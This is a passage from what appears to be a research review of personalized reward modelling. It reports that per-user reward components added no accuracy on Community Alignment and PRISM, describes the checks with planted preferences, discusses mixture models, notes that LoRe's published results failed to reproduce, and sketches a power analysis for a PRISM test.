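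On Community Alignment, removing every personal part lowered held-out accuracy by 0.0007, less than the 0.0019 spread across runs. The personal parts gave no measurable gain overall or among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons each. On both datasets, a reward direction fitted to a user's own choices predicted that user's held-out choices no better than one fitted to a randomly chosen other user.

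Another test used 60 users who had played no part in the fit. Learning a personal part from five of a new user's comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points compared with using the shared part alone, and larger samples never improved on the shared part. The shared part predicted the new users' choices 2.9 points better than the pretrained reward model used as the starting point.

Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find personal preferences if they existed. On simulated users with planted preferences, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points. When they added an artificial preference signal to the PRISM embeddings, held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They note that these checks don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings encode differently.

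This result matters for mixtures because the model, with its eight basis rewards, can represent up to eight types with linear reward heads by giving each user the weights of one type. If users really fell into such types, the model should have produced some gain, at least for those with hundreds of comparisons.

The result is weaker evidence for PRISM, where each person contributes far fewer comparisons. A mixture only has to place a person in one of K types, which takes less data than estimating personal weights. The embeddings also came from a frozen reward model, which may represent disputed qualities poorly, so a mixture that changes the features with adapters might still find types.

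The same study weakens the case for LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce its published accuracies. They report learning through correspondence with Bose and colleagues that those figures came from a bug in the released preprocessing code. On the corrected data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the test choices, about 3 percentage points below the pretrained reward model.

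PRISM would suit a first test of an EM-fitted mixture. In *PEBS*, a single reward model trained on 1,113 users predicted 64.00% of the 5,402 choices by 278 held-out users. Each held-out user made about 19 comparisons, so roughly 10 could be used to infer the user's type and 10 to score the predictions. If a mixture and a single model disagreed on one choice in ten, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be at least 0.6 points, so the test could detect a gain of about two points, but not much less.
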